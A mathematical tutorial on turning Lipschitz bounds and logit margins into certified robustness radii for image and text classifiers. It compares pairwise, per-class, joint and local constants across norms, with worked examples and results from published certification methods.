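# Turning Lipschitz bounds and logit margins into certified robustness radii

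## Classifiers, logits, norms and what a certified radius promises

A certified robustness radius is a distance around one input to a classifier, together with a proof that no change to the input within that distance alters the classifier's prediction. The inputs are usually images and the classifiers are usually neural networks. The proof method covered here, one of several, uses the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores at the input and a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. This limit is called a Lipschitz bound, after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down a version of the condition in 1864 while studying Fourier series.

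Robustness needs a proof because small changes to an input can make a classifier fail. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues showed that deliberately altered inputs can evade support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named such inputs adversarial examples. The altered image can look identical to the original on a screen and still receive a different label. Random noise of the same size seldom changes the label, but an optimisation routine can find a perturbation that does with little computation. A classifier can therefore do well on every noisy test image even when each one has a misclassified neighbour very close to it.

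### Scores, logits and margins

The classifier uses a score function F: R^d → R^K, which takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns K scores, one for each class. The classifier then picks the class with the largest score. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 and K is 10. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, d is 784 and K is 10.

The score F_i(x) is the logit of class i. Many networks end with a softmax, a function that turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the largest logit determines the prediction, and the analysis in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) needs only the part of the network before the softmax.

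The margin at x is the logit of the predicted class y minus the largest other logit, F_y(x) − max_{j≠y} F_j(x). If the logits are 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and −0.3 for "ship", the margin is 1.5. The margin over a particular class j is F_y(x) − F_j(x), so the margin over "ship" is 4.4. Margins defined this way are never negative, but Tsuzuku and colleagues subtract from the logit of the true class, which makes their margin negative whenever the network is wrong.

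### Norms, gradients and dual norms

We need a norm to say whether a perturbation is small. A norm assigns a size to a perturbation δ, which lists the change to each pixel. Three norms matter here. For example, an image of four pixels with values from 0 to 1 could have the perturbation δ = (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.2).

| Norm | How to compute it | Size of δ | Dual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | add up the absolute changes | 0.5 | L-infinity |
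| L2 | square the changes, add them, take the root | 0.3 | L2 |
| L-infinity | take the largest absolute change | 0.2 | L1 |

One and the same perturbation has three sizes, so a radius without a norm attached means nothing.

The last column is about gradients. For a function g that outputs a single number, such as one logit or the difference between two, the gradient at x lists the rates at which g changes as each pixel changes. Suppose g is linear with gradient a = (2, −1, 0, 2). Then adding δ to the input raises g by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 + 0 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9.

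The most a perturbation can raise it depends on the norm that limits the perturbation's size. If the limit is 0.2 in L-infinity, every pixel can move by 0.2 in whichever direction helps, so the largest increase is 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0 + 2) = 1.0, the limit times the gradient's L1 norm. If the limit is 0.3 in L2, the best choice is to move along the gradient, as δ does, and the largest increase is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, the limit times the gradient's L2 norm. The norm applied to the gradient is called the dual of the norm applied to the input. In general, by Hölder's inequality, the change in a linear function with gradient a is at most ‖a‖_q · ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, with 1/∞ counting as zero.

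### The Lipschitz constant

A margin alone does not give the distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues plot how a ResNet-56, an ordinary deep image classifier, behaves around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and drops to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. For a second network, built so that its scores cannot change quickly, they obtain a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. The ResNet has no known, small limit on how quickly its scores can change.

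The Lipschitz constant supplies that limit. It is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The norm on the left measures outputs and the norm on the right measures inputs, and they need not be the same. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write both norms into the symbol for the constant. They concede that the notation is non-standard, but it prevents a good deal of confusion. The linear function above has constant 3 for inputs in L2 and 5 for inputs in L-infinity. Its output is a single number, so the output norm is just the absolute value. A full vector of logits requires a choice of output norm too.

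The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on all of R^d with one output is the supremum of the dual norm of its gradient. The same is true of networks with kinks if the supremum is taken over the points where the gradient exists.

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but a certificate can use any proven upper bound on it, called a Lipschitz bound, instead. A bound that is too high makes the certified radius smaller than it could have been, but still valid.

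As Brau and colleagues point out, "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose score function is Lipschitz. A classifier with more than one possible answer cannot itself be Lipschitz, because its output jumps from one class to another at a boundary. Some score functions also have no finite Lipschitz constant. Standard dot-product attention, the core of the transformer architecture, is an example, because its rate of change grows without limit as the size of the input increases.

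For most other networks, a bound is computed by combining bounds for the individual layers. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) give a simple version of the argument in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which stretches the L2 distance between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. Adding a fixed bias doesn't change the distance, because the bias cancels in the difference. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two numbers further apart. So if three layers stretch distances by at most 2, 1 and 3, the whole network stretches them by at most 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. This product is always a valid bound, but it is often loose because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most.

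### Stable, correct, or merely unbroken

A number r is a certified radius at x, in a stated norm, if there is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer at x and at every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. This makes r a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the top two classes tie. Any smaller radius is also certified. Each radius applies to a single input, and no positive radius holds at every input. Tobler and colleagues write that "no useful classifier can be robust everywhere", because any classifier with more than one answer has inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary.

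A certified radius guarantees that a prediction is stable, even if the prediction is wrong. If a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog" by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will return "dog" throughout the ball. A program that certifies new inputs can't guarantee correctness because it has no access to the true labels. A classifier that returns "dog" for everything has an infinite certified radius at every input, but only 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues include correctness in their definition of a "guarded area", a ball throughout which the network returns the true label, so the definition can be applied only to labelled data.

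Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of labelled test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least ε. It is also called certified robust accuracy or verified-robust accuracy. The always-"dog" classifier scores 10% on CIFAR-10 at every ε, which is a useful baseline for reading results at large radii.

The usual L2 test radii are 36/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 and 1.58 on MNIST, according to *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021). These perturbations are modest. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of size 36/255, about 0.14, can shift one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 colour values in the image by roughly two thirds of a step each. On MNIST, a radius of 1.58 allows a shift of about 14 steps in every pixel.

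In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) also test at 72/255 and 108/255 on CIFAR-10, and at 36/255 and 1 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. Their best CIFAR-10 network classifies 92.7% of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

A third property, surviving attacks, is easy to mistake for a guarantee. The usual attack in this literature is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts near the input, repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and pulls the result back into the permitted ball after each step. If PGD finds a misclassified point, the prediction is not robust at that radius. If it finds none, there may be no such point, or the search may have been too weak. Past failures are a reason to be suspicious of defences that have only survived attacks. Tsuzuku and colleagues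 cite a review by Athalye and colleagues of defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018. Many of these defences failed to protect their networks soon after the acceptances came out.

The share of inputs that are both classified correctly and robust therefore lies between certified accuracy, a lower bound, and accuracy under attack, an upper bound. Leino and colleagues measured both bounds for ordinary networks and for networks trained with their method, GloRo, which rewards predictions that a Lipschitz bound can certify.

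| Test set and L2 radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | ordinary | 99.2% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | GloRo | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |

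In the first two rows, the MNIST networks perform almost equally well under attack, but one has certificates for nearly all of its test images and the other, the ordinary network, has none. The ordinary network may well be robust on most of those images, but we can't tell from these figures. On CIFAR-10, the GloRo network's upper and lower bounds differ by 10.8 percentage points. In a test set of 10,000, that is about 1,080 images that PGD failed to break but the certificate doesn't cover.

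Brau and colleagues argue that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, and the ordinary MNIST network may be robust without being certifiable. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but if its margins are small, the certified radii are tiny and the classifier isn't robust.

### Other routes to a guarantee

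Two other families of methods also provide guarantees. Complete verification determines whether any perturbation within a given radius of an input changes the prediction. The answer is deterministic, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Leino and colleagues report that such tools run out of time or memory on moderately large convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that takes a majority vote of the original one over many noisy copies of the input, and its certified radius grows with the lead in that vote. It works with any base network, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and evaluations commonly accept an error rate of about 0.1%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing typically needs 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per input. A Lipschitz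 certificate is deterministic and takes one forward pass. In the comparison by Leino and colleagues, certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds with a Lipschitz bound and more than ten hours with smoothing, though smoothing reached the higher certified accuracy, 64.2% against 58.4%. The Lipschitz method is fast because a bound over all inputs depends only on the network, so it can be computed once in advance, and certifying each image then only requires computing its margin and dividing by a multiple of the bound.

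## How a Lipschitz bound and a margin give a radius

A network that separates two classes needs only one score. Let g(x) = F_1(x) − F_2(x), so that the classifier answers "1" where g is positive and "2" where g is negative, and let L be a Lipschitz bound for g in some norm. Moving the input by δ changes g by at most L · ‖δ‖. The answer cannot change until g has reached zero, which takes a change of |g(x)|. So the prediction holds whenever

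‖δ‖ < |g(x)| / L.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw this as a double cone. Two lines with slopes L and −L cross at the point (x, g(x)), and the graph of g lies between them. If g(x) is positive, the falling line reaches zero at a distance of g(x)/L, so g stays positive at any smaller distance.

For a linear score, this radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary. Suppose g is linear with the gradient (2, −1, 0, 2) used earlier, and g(x) = 0.9.

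| Norm | Lipschitz constant of g | Radius | A perturbation of that size that brings g to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 0.45 | (−0.45, 0, 0, 0) |
| L2 | 3 | 0.3 | (−0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.2) |
| L-infinity | 5 | 0.18 | (−0.18, 0.18, 0, −0.18) |

A linear function always has such a perturbation, because some direction makes Hölder's inequality an equality. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, make the same point about linear classifiers with any number of classes.

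"Exact" here means exact when pixel values have no limits. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the first pixel is 0.1, lowering it by 0.2 would give an invalid image, so the nearest valid image on the boundary may be more than 0.3 away. Hein and Andriushchenko give a fast algorithm that finds the nearest valid image for a linear classifier. Ignoring the limits is safe for a certificate, because it then covers all the valid images within the radius as well as some invalid ones.

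### More than two classes

With K classes, the prediction y survives as long as F_y − F_j stays positive for every rival j. Each of these differences is a two-class score with its own Lipschitz bound, the pairwise constant L_yj. Every rival therefore gives a radius, and the smallest one counts:

r(x) = min over j ≠ y of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj.

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) derive the formula in this form in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. A single bound that covers all pairs can replace every L_yj, but it usually gives a smaller radius.

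A class other than the runner-up can set the radius. In the earlier example, the logits were 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and −0.3 for "ship". Suppose the pairwise constants are 3 for "cat" and "dog", and 11 for "cat" and "ship". Then "dog" gives 1.5/3 = 0.5 and "ship" gives 4.4/11 = 0.4. The certified radius is the smaller value, 0.4, which comes from "ship" even though it has the lowest logit.

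### The proof, and what it takes for granted

Take any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < r(x). For every rival j,

F_y(x+δ) − F_j(x+δ) ≥ F_y(x) − F_j(x) − L_yj · ‖δ‖ > 0.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz bound for the pair. The second holds because ‖δ‖ is smaller than the ratio for class j. So y still has the largest logit at x+δ.

The first inequality needs a bound that holds everywhere in the ball, not just at the points checked. Weng and colleagues use the formula in a robustness score called CLEVER, but they only estimate the constant. They sample gradients at random points near x and extrapolate to the largest one with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, shows that this can fail when a function that rounds every pixel up to one of 255 levels is placed in front of an ordinary,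 vulnerable network. The combined function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the score indicates perfect robustness, even though the network is still about as easy to fool as before.

Goodfellow then replaces each jump with a steep ramp, because one could object that a function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant and CLEVER was never meant for it. The new function has a large Lipschitz constant. If the ramp takes up a hundredth of each step, it is a hundred times as steep as the unrounded line. Narrowing the ramps raises the true constant and makes samples less likely to land on them. Goodfellow concludes that CLEVER's estimate of a bound can't be treated as a bound.

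The Lipschitz constant in the denominator also has to use the same norm as the radius. In the table above, the L2 constant gives a radius of 0.3, which is not a valid L-infinity radius because changing three pixels by 0.18 each already reaches the boundary. The L-infinity radius of 0.18 is a valid L2 radius, because a perturbation's L-infinity norm never exceeds its L2 norm, but it is 40% smaller than the true L2 distance to the boundary.

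The inequality ‖δ‖ < r(x) is strict because at ‖δ‖ = r(x) the bound gives only F_y − F_j ≥ 0, so the two classes may tie. For a linear score, they do tie at the perturbations in the table. The classifier's prediction then depends on how its code breaks ties.

Published versions of the theorem differ on whether the guarantee covers perturbations exactly as large as the radius. Hein and Andriushchenko include them, although their own definition of an adversarial example counts a tie as a changed decision. Weng and colleagues include them too. Brau and colleagues include them in their theorem but use a strict inequality in their formula for certified accuracy. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the margin at the perturbed input is at least zero, and claim protection only against perturbations smaller than the radius. The strict reading is safe because every radius below r(x) is certified, while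 r(x) itself is certified if ties go to the predicted class.

For images this affects only the surface of the ball, but it has caused a real bug. The certifier that Tobler and colleagues verified certifies a radius ε only if ε · L_yj < F_y − F_j for every rival j. Their specification breaks ties in favour of the class listed first, but with this strict test the tie rule never matters inside a certified ball. Tobler and colleagues found that the GloRo code of Leino and colleagues accepted an output with all its logits equal as robust at every radius, although its margin is zero and so the correct radius is zero. Someone who knows the network's weights can use gradient descent to search for an input that produces such an output, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for models of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing).

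### Constants that hold only near the input

The proof never looks outside the ball, so a constant that holds inside the ball is enough. Hein and Andriushchenko built their 2017 theorem on this, and they describe it as the first formal robustness guarantee for individual inputs. It assumes that the logits are continuously differentiable. For a ball of radius R around x in the Lp norm, define the local constant

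L_yj(R) = max over z with ‖z − x‖_p ≤ R of ‖∇F_y(z) − ∇F_j(z)‖_q,

where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. The theorem says that the prediction does not change for perturbations of size up to

max over R > 0 of min { min over j ≠ y of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj(R), R }.

Their proof writes the change in F_y − F_j as an integral of its gradient along the straight line from x to x+δ. Hölder's inequality bounds the integrand by ‖δ‖_p times the dual norm of the gradient. If x+δ lies inside the ball, so does the whole line, so L_yj(R) bounds that dual norm at every point on it. Weng and colleagues later gave a shorter proof that uses Lipschitz continuity and no calculus, and extended the result to ReLU networks, whose logits are not differentiable everywhere.

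The R at the end of the formula is a cap, and leaving it out can make the certificate false. For example, suppose a score with a single input equals 2 at x, falls at a rate of 1 up to a distance of 0.5 on either side, and falls at a rate of 10 beyond that. For R = 0.5 the local constant is 1, so without the cap the formula would give a radius of 2/1 = 2. But the score falls to 1.5 at a distance of 0.5 and reaches zero at 0.65. The constant of 1 holds only inside the ball for which it was computed, so it can certify a radius of at most 0.5.

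The example also shows that a local constant can certify a larger radius than the global one. The global constant of this score is 10, which certifies only 2/10 = 0.2, while the local constant certifies 0.5. The true distance is 0.65. As R grows, the local constant never decreases, so the ratio of the margin to that constant never increases. The best choice of R is therefore where the ratio drops below R, which Hein and Andriushchenko find by binary search.

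They compared global and local Lipschitz constants on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and a smooth version of ReLU. The radius from the global constant averaged between 21% and 69% of the local radius on MNIST, depending on how they regularised the network, and between 13% and 24% on CIFAR-10. They attribute this gap to the shape of an ideal robust classifier, which would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. A global constant reflects only the transitions, even for an input far from all of them.

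A local constant takes more computation than a global one, because it needs a new bound for every input and every R tried. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a closed-form bound for networks with one hidden layer, and they warn that the computation their technique requires grows quickly with more layers. Global constants have proved useful for deep networks, at least for those trained with certification in mind, although Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that they would be too coarse. All the certificates of LipNeXt, the network of Hu and colleagues, rest on a global constant.

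### What a margin is worth by itself

Multiply every logit by 10. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the classifier gives the same answer to every input, and the decision boundary doesn't move. The margin in the cat example rises from 1.5 to 15, and the pairwise constants rise from 3 and 11 to 30 and 110. The radius is still 0.4. The same cancellation happens for any positive factor c:

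(c · F_y(x) − c · F_j(x)) / (c · L_yj) = (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj.

We can't tell whether a margin of 15 is good without knowing the Lipschitz constant that goes with it. Adding the same function of x to every logit has no effect, because it cancels in every difference between logits.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls as margins grow. Training can therefore lower the loss on images the network already classifies correctly by scaling up the last layer, which makes the network no more robust. Fazlyab and colleagues note that the logits may also change rapidly close to the boundary, which is a second reason a larger logit margin need not mean a larger distance in the input.

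The ResNet-56 in the comparison by Brau and colleagues shows that a margin alone can be misleading. They plot the margin on a plane through the CIFAR-10 image, with one axis in the direction in which the margin falls fastest at the image and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance. Some rival class's logit reaches the predicted class's logit over that distance, so the pairwise constant for that rival must be at least about 146, and no valid certified radius for this image can exceed about 0.07.

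The second network in the comparison is 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues divide the margin by √2 for such a network, so its certified radius of 0.24 implies a margin of about 0.34, one thirtieth of the ResNet's. Yet its nearest boundary is more than three times as far away. The true gap may be even larger, because 0.24 is a proven minimum, while the ResNet's 0.07 is the distance to a boundary point that they found, which may not be the nearest. Although this is only one image, it shows that a network with a larger margin can be easier to fool.

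### Why not use the probabilities?

One can also build a valid certificate from softmax probabilities instead of logits, but it is weaker and depends on the scale of the logits. A gap of 0.6 between probabilities doesn't mean the same thing for every network, even though probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

The certificate requires a Lipschitz constant for softmax. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the constant is 1/2 in every Lp norm and that no smaller constant works. With two classes, the probability gap therefore changes at most half as fast as the logit gap. If the logit gap has Lipschitz constant L_yj, the probability gap has a constant of at most L_yj/2, and the radius is the probability gap divided by L_yj/2.

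Suppose there are just two classes, with a logit margin of 1.5 and a pairwise Lipschitz constant of 3. The logits give a certified radius of 1.5/3 = 0.5. The probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.18, so their gap is 0.635. The gap's Lipschitz constant is 1.5, which gives a radius of 0.635/1.5 = 0.42. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes neither the predicted classes nor the decision boundary, and the logit radius remains 0.5. But the probability gap rises only to almost 1, its ceiling, while its constant rises tenfold to 15, so the radius from the probabilities falls to 0.07.

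In general, the probability gap for a logit margin m is tanh(m/2), which is never more than m/2, so the radius certified from probabilities is never larger than the one certified from logits. The two radii nearly agree when m is small, but the probability radius levels off at 2/L_yj as m grows.

Mixing the two calculations is worse than choosing the weaker one, because it can overstate the radius. Dividing the logit margin of 1.5 by the probability constant of 1.5 gives a radius of 1, twice what the proof supports. A softmax constant that is too small has a similar effect. Many papers have used 1, which is valid but gives smaller radii than necessary. Nair also cites a paper that reports 1/4, which would double every radius computed from probabilities. If a program returns only probabilities, the simplest remedy is to recover the logit margin from them, since the logarithm of p_y/p_j equals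 F_y − F_j exactly, apart from rounding.

### Distances that don't come from a norm

The proof needs a number L_yj for which the difference between two logits changes by at most L_yj times the distance between two inputs. The distance doesn't have to come from a norm, and the inputs don't have to be lists of numbers. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) therefore certify text classifiers using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. For example, "cat" and "cart" are at distance 1. An Lp norm can't compare texts of different lengths directly because they have no difference vector.

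The classifier represents each character by a vector, passes the sequence of vectors through convolutional layers, sums the results over all positions, and multiplies the sum by a final matrix. Inserting or deleting a character changes the sequence of vectors by at most the length of the longest character vector. Replacing a character changes the sequence by at most the greatest distance between two character vectors. The larger of these two numbers is a Lipschitz bound for the first step, and multiplying it by bounds for the remaining layers gives a pairwise constant per edit.

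The radius is the usual ratio, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues round down to a whole number of edits, so a ratio of 2.7 certifies two edits. In the continuous case, ties affect only the boundary of the certified region, but here they can change the radius by a whole edit. If the ratio is exactly 2, two edits could produce a tie, so a proof that rules out ties covers only one edit.

On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, their best model classifies 74.8% of texts correctly and has a certified accuracy of 38.8% at one edit. Trying every possible single edit, up to 85,686 for one text, showed that the model is correct and robust on 62.1%. The certificate therefore misses more than a third of the robust texts, but it takes about a hundredth of a second, while the exhaustive check takes 29 seconds. At two edits the exhaustive check is no longer feasible, and the certified accuracy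 falls to 13.9%, which is poor because a classifier that always named the same topic would score about 25% at any distance.

The Lipschitz bound in the denominator also determines the result here. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, a model with ordinary training reached 87.2% accuracy on the validation texts with a Lipschitz bound of 129 per edit. Certifying even one edit would require a logit margin above 129, and the certificate covered none of the texts. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues built the same kind of model to have a bound of 1, its accuracy was 66.6% and its certified accuracy 7.2%. A model that always gave the more common answer would score 55.7% on both measures.

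## Bounding each logit separately or all logits together

The certificate requires a pairwise constant for every pair of classes, which means 45 constants for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. Bounding each logit separately, or the whole logit vector at once, is often easier. Both approaches give a valid radius, but it may be smaller than the one from pairwise constants. Whether separate bounds or a single joint bound gives the larger radius depends on how the logits change relative to one another.

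### One constant per class

Let K_i be a Lipschitz bound for the logit of class i alone. A perturbation δ lowers F_y by at most K_y · ‖δ‖ and raises F_j by at most K_j · ‖δ‖, so the margin over class j shrinks by at most (K_y + K_j) · ‖δ‖. In other words, L_yj ≤ K_y + K_j, and the prediction holds for every perturbation smaller than

min over j ≠ y of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / (K_y + K_j).

If every logit has the same Lipschitz bound K_max, the certified radius is margin/(2 · K_max). K without a subscript is the number of classes. The argument works in any input norm.

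In the earlier example, the logits were 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and −0.3 for "ship". If the per-class constants are 2, 2 and 10, the radius is 1.5/4 = 0.375 against "dog" and 4.4/12 = 0.367 against "ship". The certified radius is the smaller one, 0.367, slightly less than the 0.4 from the pairwise constants of 3 and 11.

GloRo mainly uses this form of the certificate, which Leino and colleagues build into the network as an extra output. For a chosen radius ε, the extra output is the largest value of F_j(x) + (K_y + K_j) · ε over the rivals j. The network abstains if this value is at least as large as the winning logit. In the example, the extra output is 4.04 at ε = 0.36, so the network predicts "cat". At ε = 0.37 it is 4.14, which is more than the winning logit of 4.1, so the network abstains.

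Abstaining also gives a guarantee that covers all inputs at once. If the network outputs a label only when it can certify a radius of ε/2, two inputs within ε of each other can't receive different labels, because their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both and would have to be assigned both labels.

Adding K_y and K_j assumes that one perturbation can lower the predicted logit and raise the rival logit, both as fast as possible. Leino and colleagues call this assumption conservative. For linear logits and L2 perturbations, it holds only if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

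### One constant for all logits

Tsuzuku and colleagues start instead from a joint constant L, for which ‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂. Their Proposition 1 implies that no perturbation smaller than

margin / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction.

Suppose that L · ‖δ‖₂ = 1. If the predicted logit falls by a and a rival rises by b, the joint bound requires a² + b² ≤ 1. If the predicted logit falls by 1, the rival can't move, and the margin shrinks by 1. The margin shrinks most when a = b ≈ 0.707, for a total of about 1.414, which is where the √2 comes from. Separate bounds of 1 on each logit would also allow a = b = 1, which shrinks the margin by 2. The joint bound rules this out because the vector of logits would have moved by at least √2.

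The runner-up at x+δ may be a different class from the runner-up at x. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove in a short lemma that the largest rival logit can't change by more than the rival logit that changes most. So the worst case still involves just two logits, the predicted class's and one rival's.

In the cat example, the joint constant must be at least 10, because a vector changes by at least as much as any one of its entries. So the joint radius is at most 1.5/(√2 × 10) = 0.106, less than a third of the 0.367 from separate bounds. The steep "ship" logit determines the joint constant, and the certificate applies that constant to "dog" as well.

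### The factor in other norms

Luo and colleagues derive the factor for every Lp norm. Write e_i for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so that F_y − F_j is the dot product of e_y − e_j with F. If L is a joint constant with the p-norm on both inputs and outputs, Hölder's inequality shows that F_y − F_j changes by at most

‖e_y − e_j‖_q · ‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖_p ≤ 2^(1/q) · L · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

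The radius is the margin divided by 2^(1/q) · L. The 2 is there because e_y − e_j has two non-zero entries, 1 and −1.

| Norm | q | Factor 2^(1/q) | What the joint bound allows when L · ‖δ‖ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ∞ | 1 | the sizes of all the logit changes add up to at most 1 |
| L2 | 2 | √2 | the squares of the changes add up to at most 1 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 2 | every logit can change by up to 1 |

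In L-infinity, the smallest joint constant equals the largest per-class constant, K_max, because the norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry. Joint and separate bounds therefore both give a radius of margin/(2 · K_max).

Three papers write the factor differently but get the same radius. Brau and colleagues divide the margin by the q-th root of 2, and Luo and colleagues divide it by 2^(1−1/p). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, multiply it by 2^(1/p)/2.

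The factor of 2 in L-infinity can't be improved in general. Zhang and colleagues consider inputs that consist only of zeros and ones, so any two different inputs are at L-infinity distance 1. They show that, however these inputs are split into two classes, some classifier with a joint constant of 1 has a margin of 1 at every one of them, which certifies a radius of 1/2. A larger radius is impossible when both classes occur, because the balls around two inputs with different labels would overlap. Dividing by √2 instead would give a radius of 0.71 and certify the points in the overlap for both classes.

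The factor depends only on the norm for the outputs. For example, if we measure perturbations in L-infinity and logits in L2, the factor is √2, but L has to be the constant for that pair of norms.

Luo and colleagues also give a shorter argument for √2, which reaches the right answer but has a gap. They stack the predicted logit and the best rival logit into a vector with two entries. Each entry has a constant of at most L, so the vector has a constant of at most √(L² + L²) = √2 · L, which they take as the constant of the margin. However, the margin is the difference between the two entries, and subtracting them can multiply the constant by another √2, giving 2L. The sound argument uses the fact that both logits belong to a vector whose joint constant is L.

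### Does separate bounding lose a factor of √2?

In L2, one certificate divides by 2 · K_max and the other by √2 · L. It is tempting to conclude that separate bounding loses a factor of √2, but that follows only if K_max and L are the same number. In general,

K_max ≤ L ≤ √(K_1² + … + K_K²) ≤ √K · K_max,

where L is the smallest joint constant and each K_i is the smallest constant for its logit. The middle inequality is the rule for stacking functions that Tsuzuku and colleagues prove: the squared change of a vector is the sum of the squared changes of its entries.

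The left-hand inequality gives 2 · K_max ≤ 2L = √2 · (√2 · L). So the separate denominator is at most √2 times the joint one. The right-hand inequality limits the loss in the other direction:

√2 · L ≤ √(2K) · K_max = √(K/2) · (2 · K_max).

The joint denominator can therefore be up to √(K/2) times the separate one. This maximum is 1 for two classes, 2.2 for ten and 22 for a thousand. The ratio can be higher if the per-class constants differ and the certificate uses K_y + K_j for each pair, as with the "ship" logit.

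The loss of √2 is real when a program computes only a joint bound L, for example by multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers, and uses it as the bound for every logit. This is valid, since K_i ≤ L, but it gives margin/(2L), whereas Proposition 1 gives margin/(√2 · L) with the same L. A proper per-class bound uses only the row of last-layer weights for class i. The L2 norm of that row is never more than the spectral norm of the whole matrix and can be much less.

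### Two logits at an angle

Two linear logits are enough to show when each certificate is exact. Let both gradients have L2 length 1, with an angle θ between them. Each K_i is 1, so the separate denominator is always 2. The pairwise constant is the length of the gradients' difference, 2 · sin(θ/2). The joint constant is √(1 + |cos θ|), the largest singular value of the matrix that has the two gradients as its rows. For a margin of 1, the radii are as follows.

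| Angle between gradients | True radius | Joint bound | Separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° (opposite) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 120° | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 90° (orthogonal) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0° (identical) | infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the gradients are opposite, one perturbation changes both logits at their maximum rates, as separate bounding conservatively assumes, so the separate bound is exact. When the gradients are orthogonal, separate bounding loses the full factor of √2. The joint bound is exact for every angle from 90° to 180°.

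Below 90°, the joint radius shrinks again while the true radius grows. In the extreme case of identical gradients, the two logits rise and fall together, so their difference never changes and no perturbation can alter the prediction. Yet both certificates stop at 0.5. A bound on the difference itself would give the correct, infinite radius. Leino et al. and Tsuzuku et al. both offer such a bound as a tighter alternative, and Tsuzuku et al. used theirs for the radii they reported.

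### A term that all the logits share

The joint bound is loosest relative to separate bounds when many logits share a gradient direction. If all K logits have the same unit gradient, every K_i is still 1, but the vector of logits changes by √K per unit of movement in that direction, so L = √K. The joint denominator is then √20 ≈ 4.5 with ten classes and about 45 with a thousand, while the denominator for separate bounds is 2 in both cases. This is the worst case that the inequality above allows.

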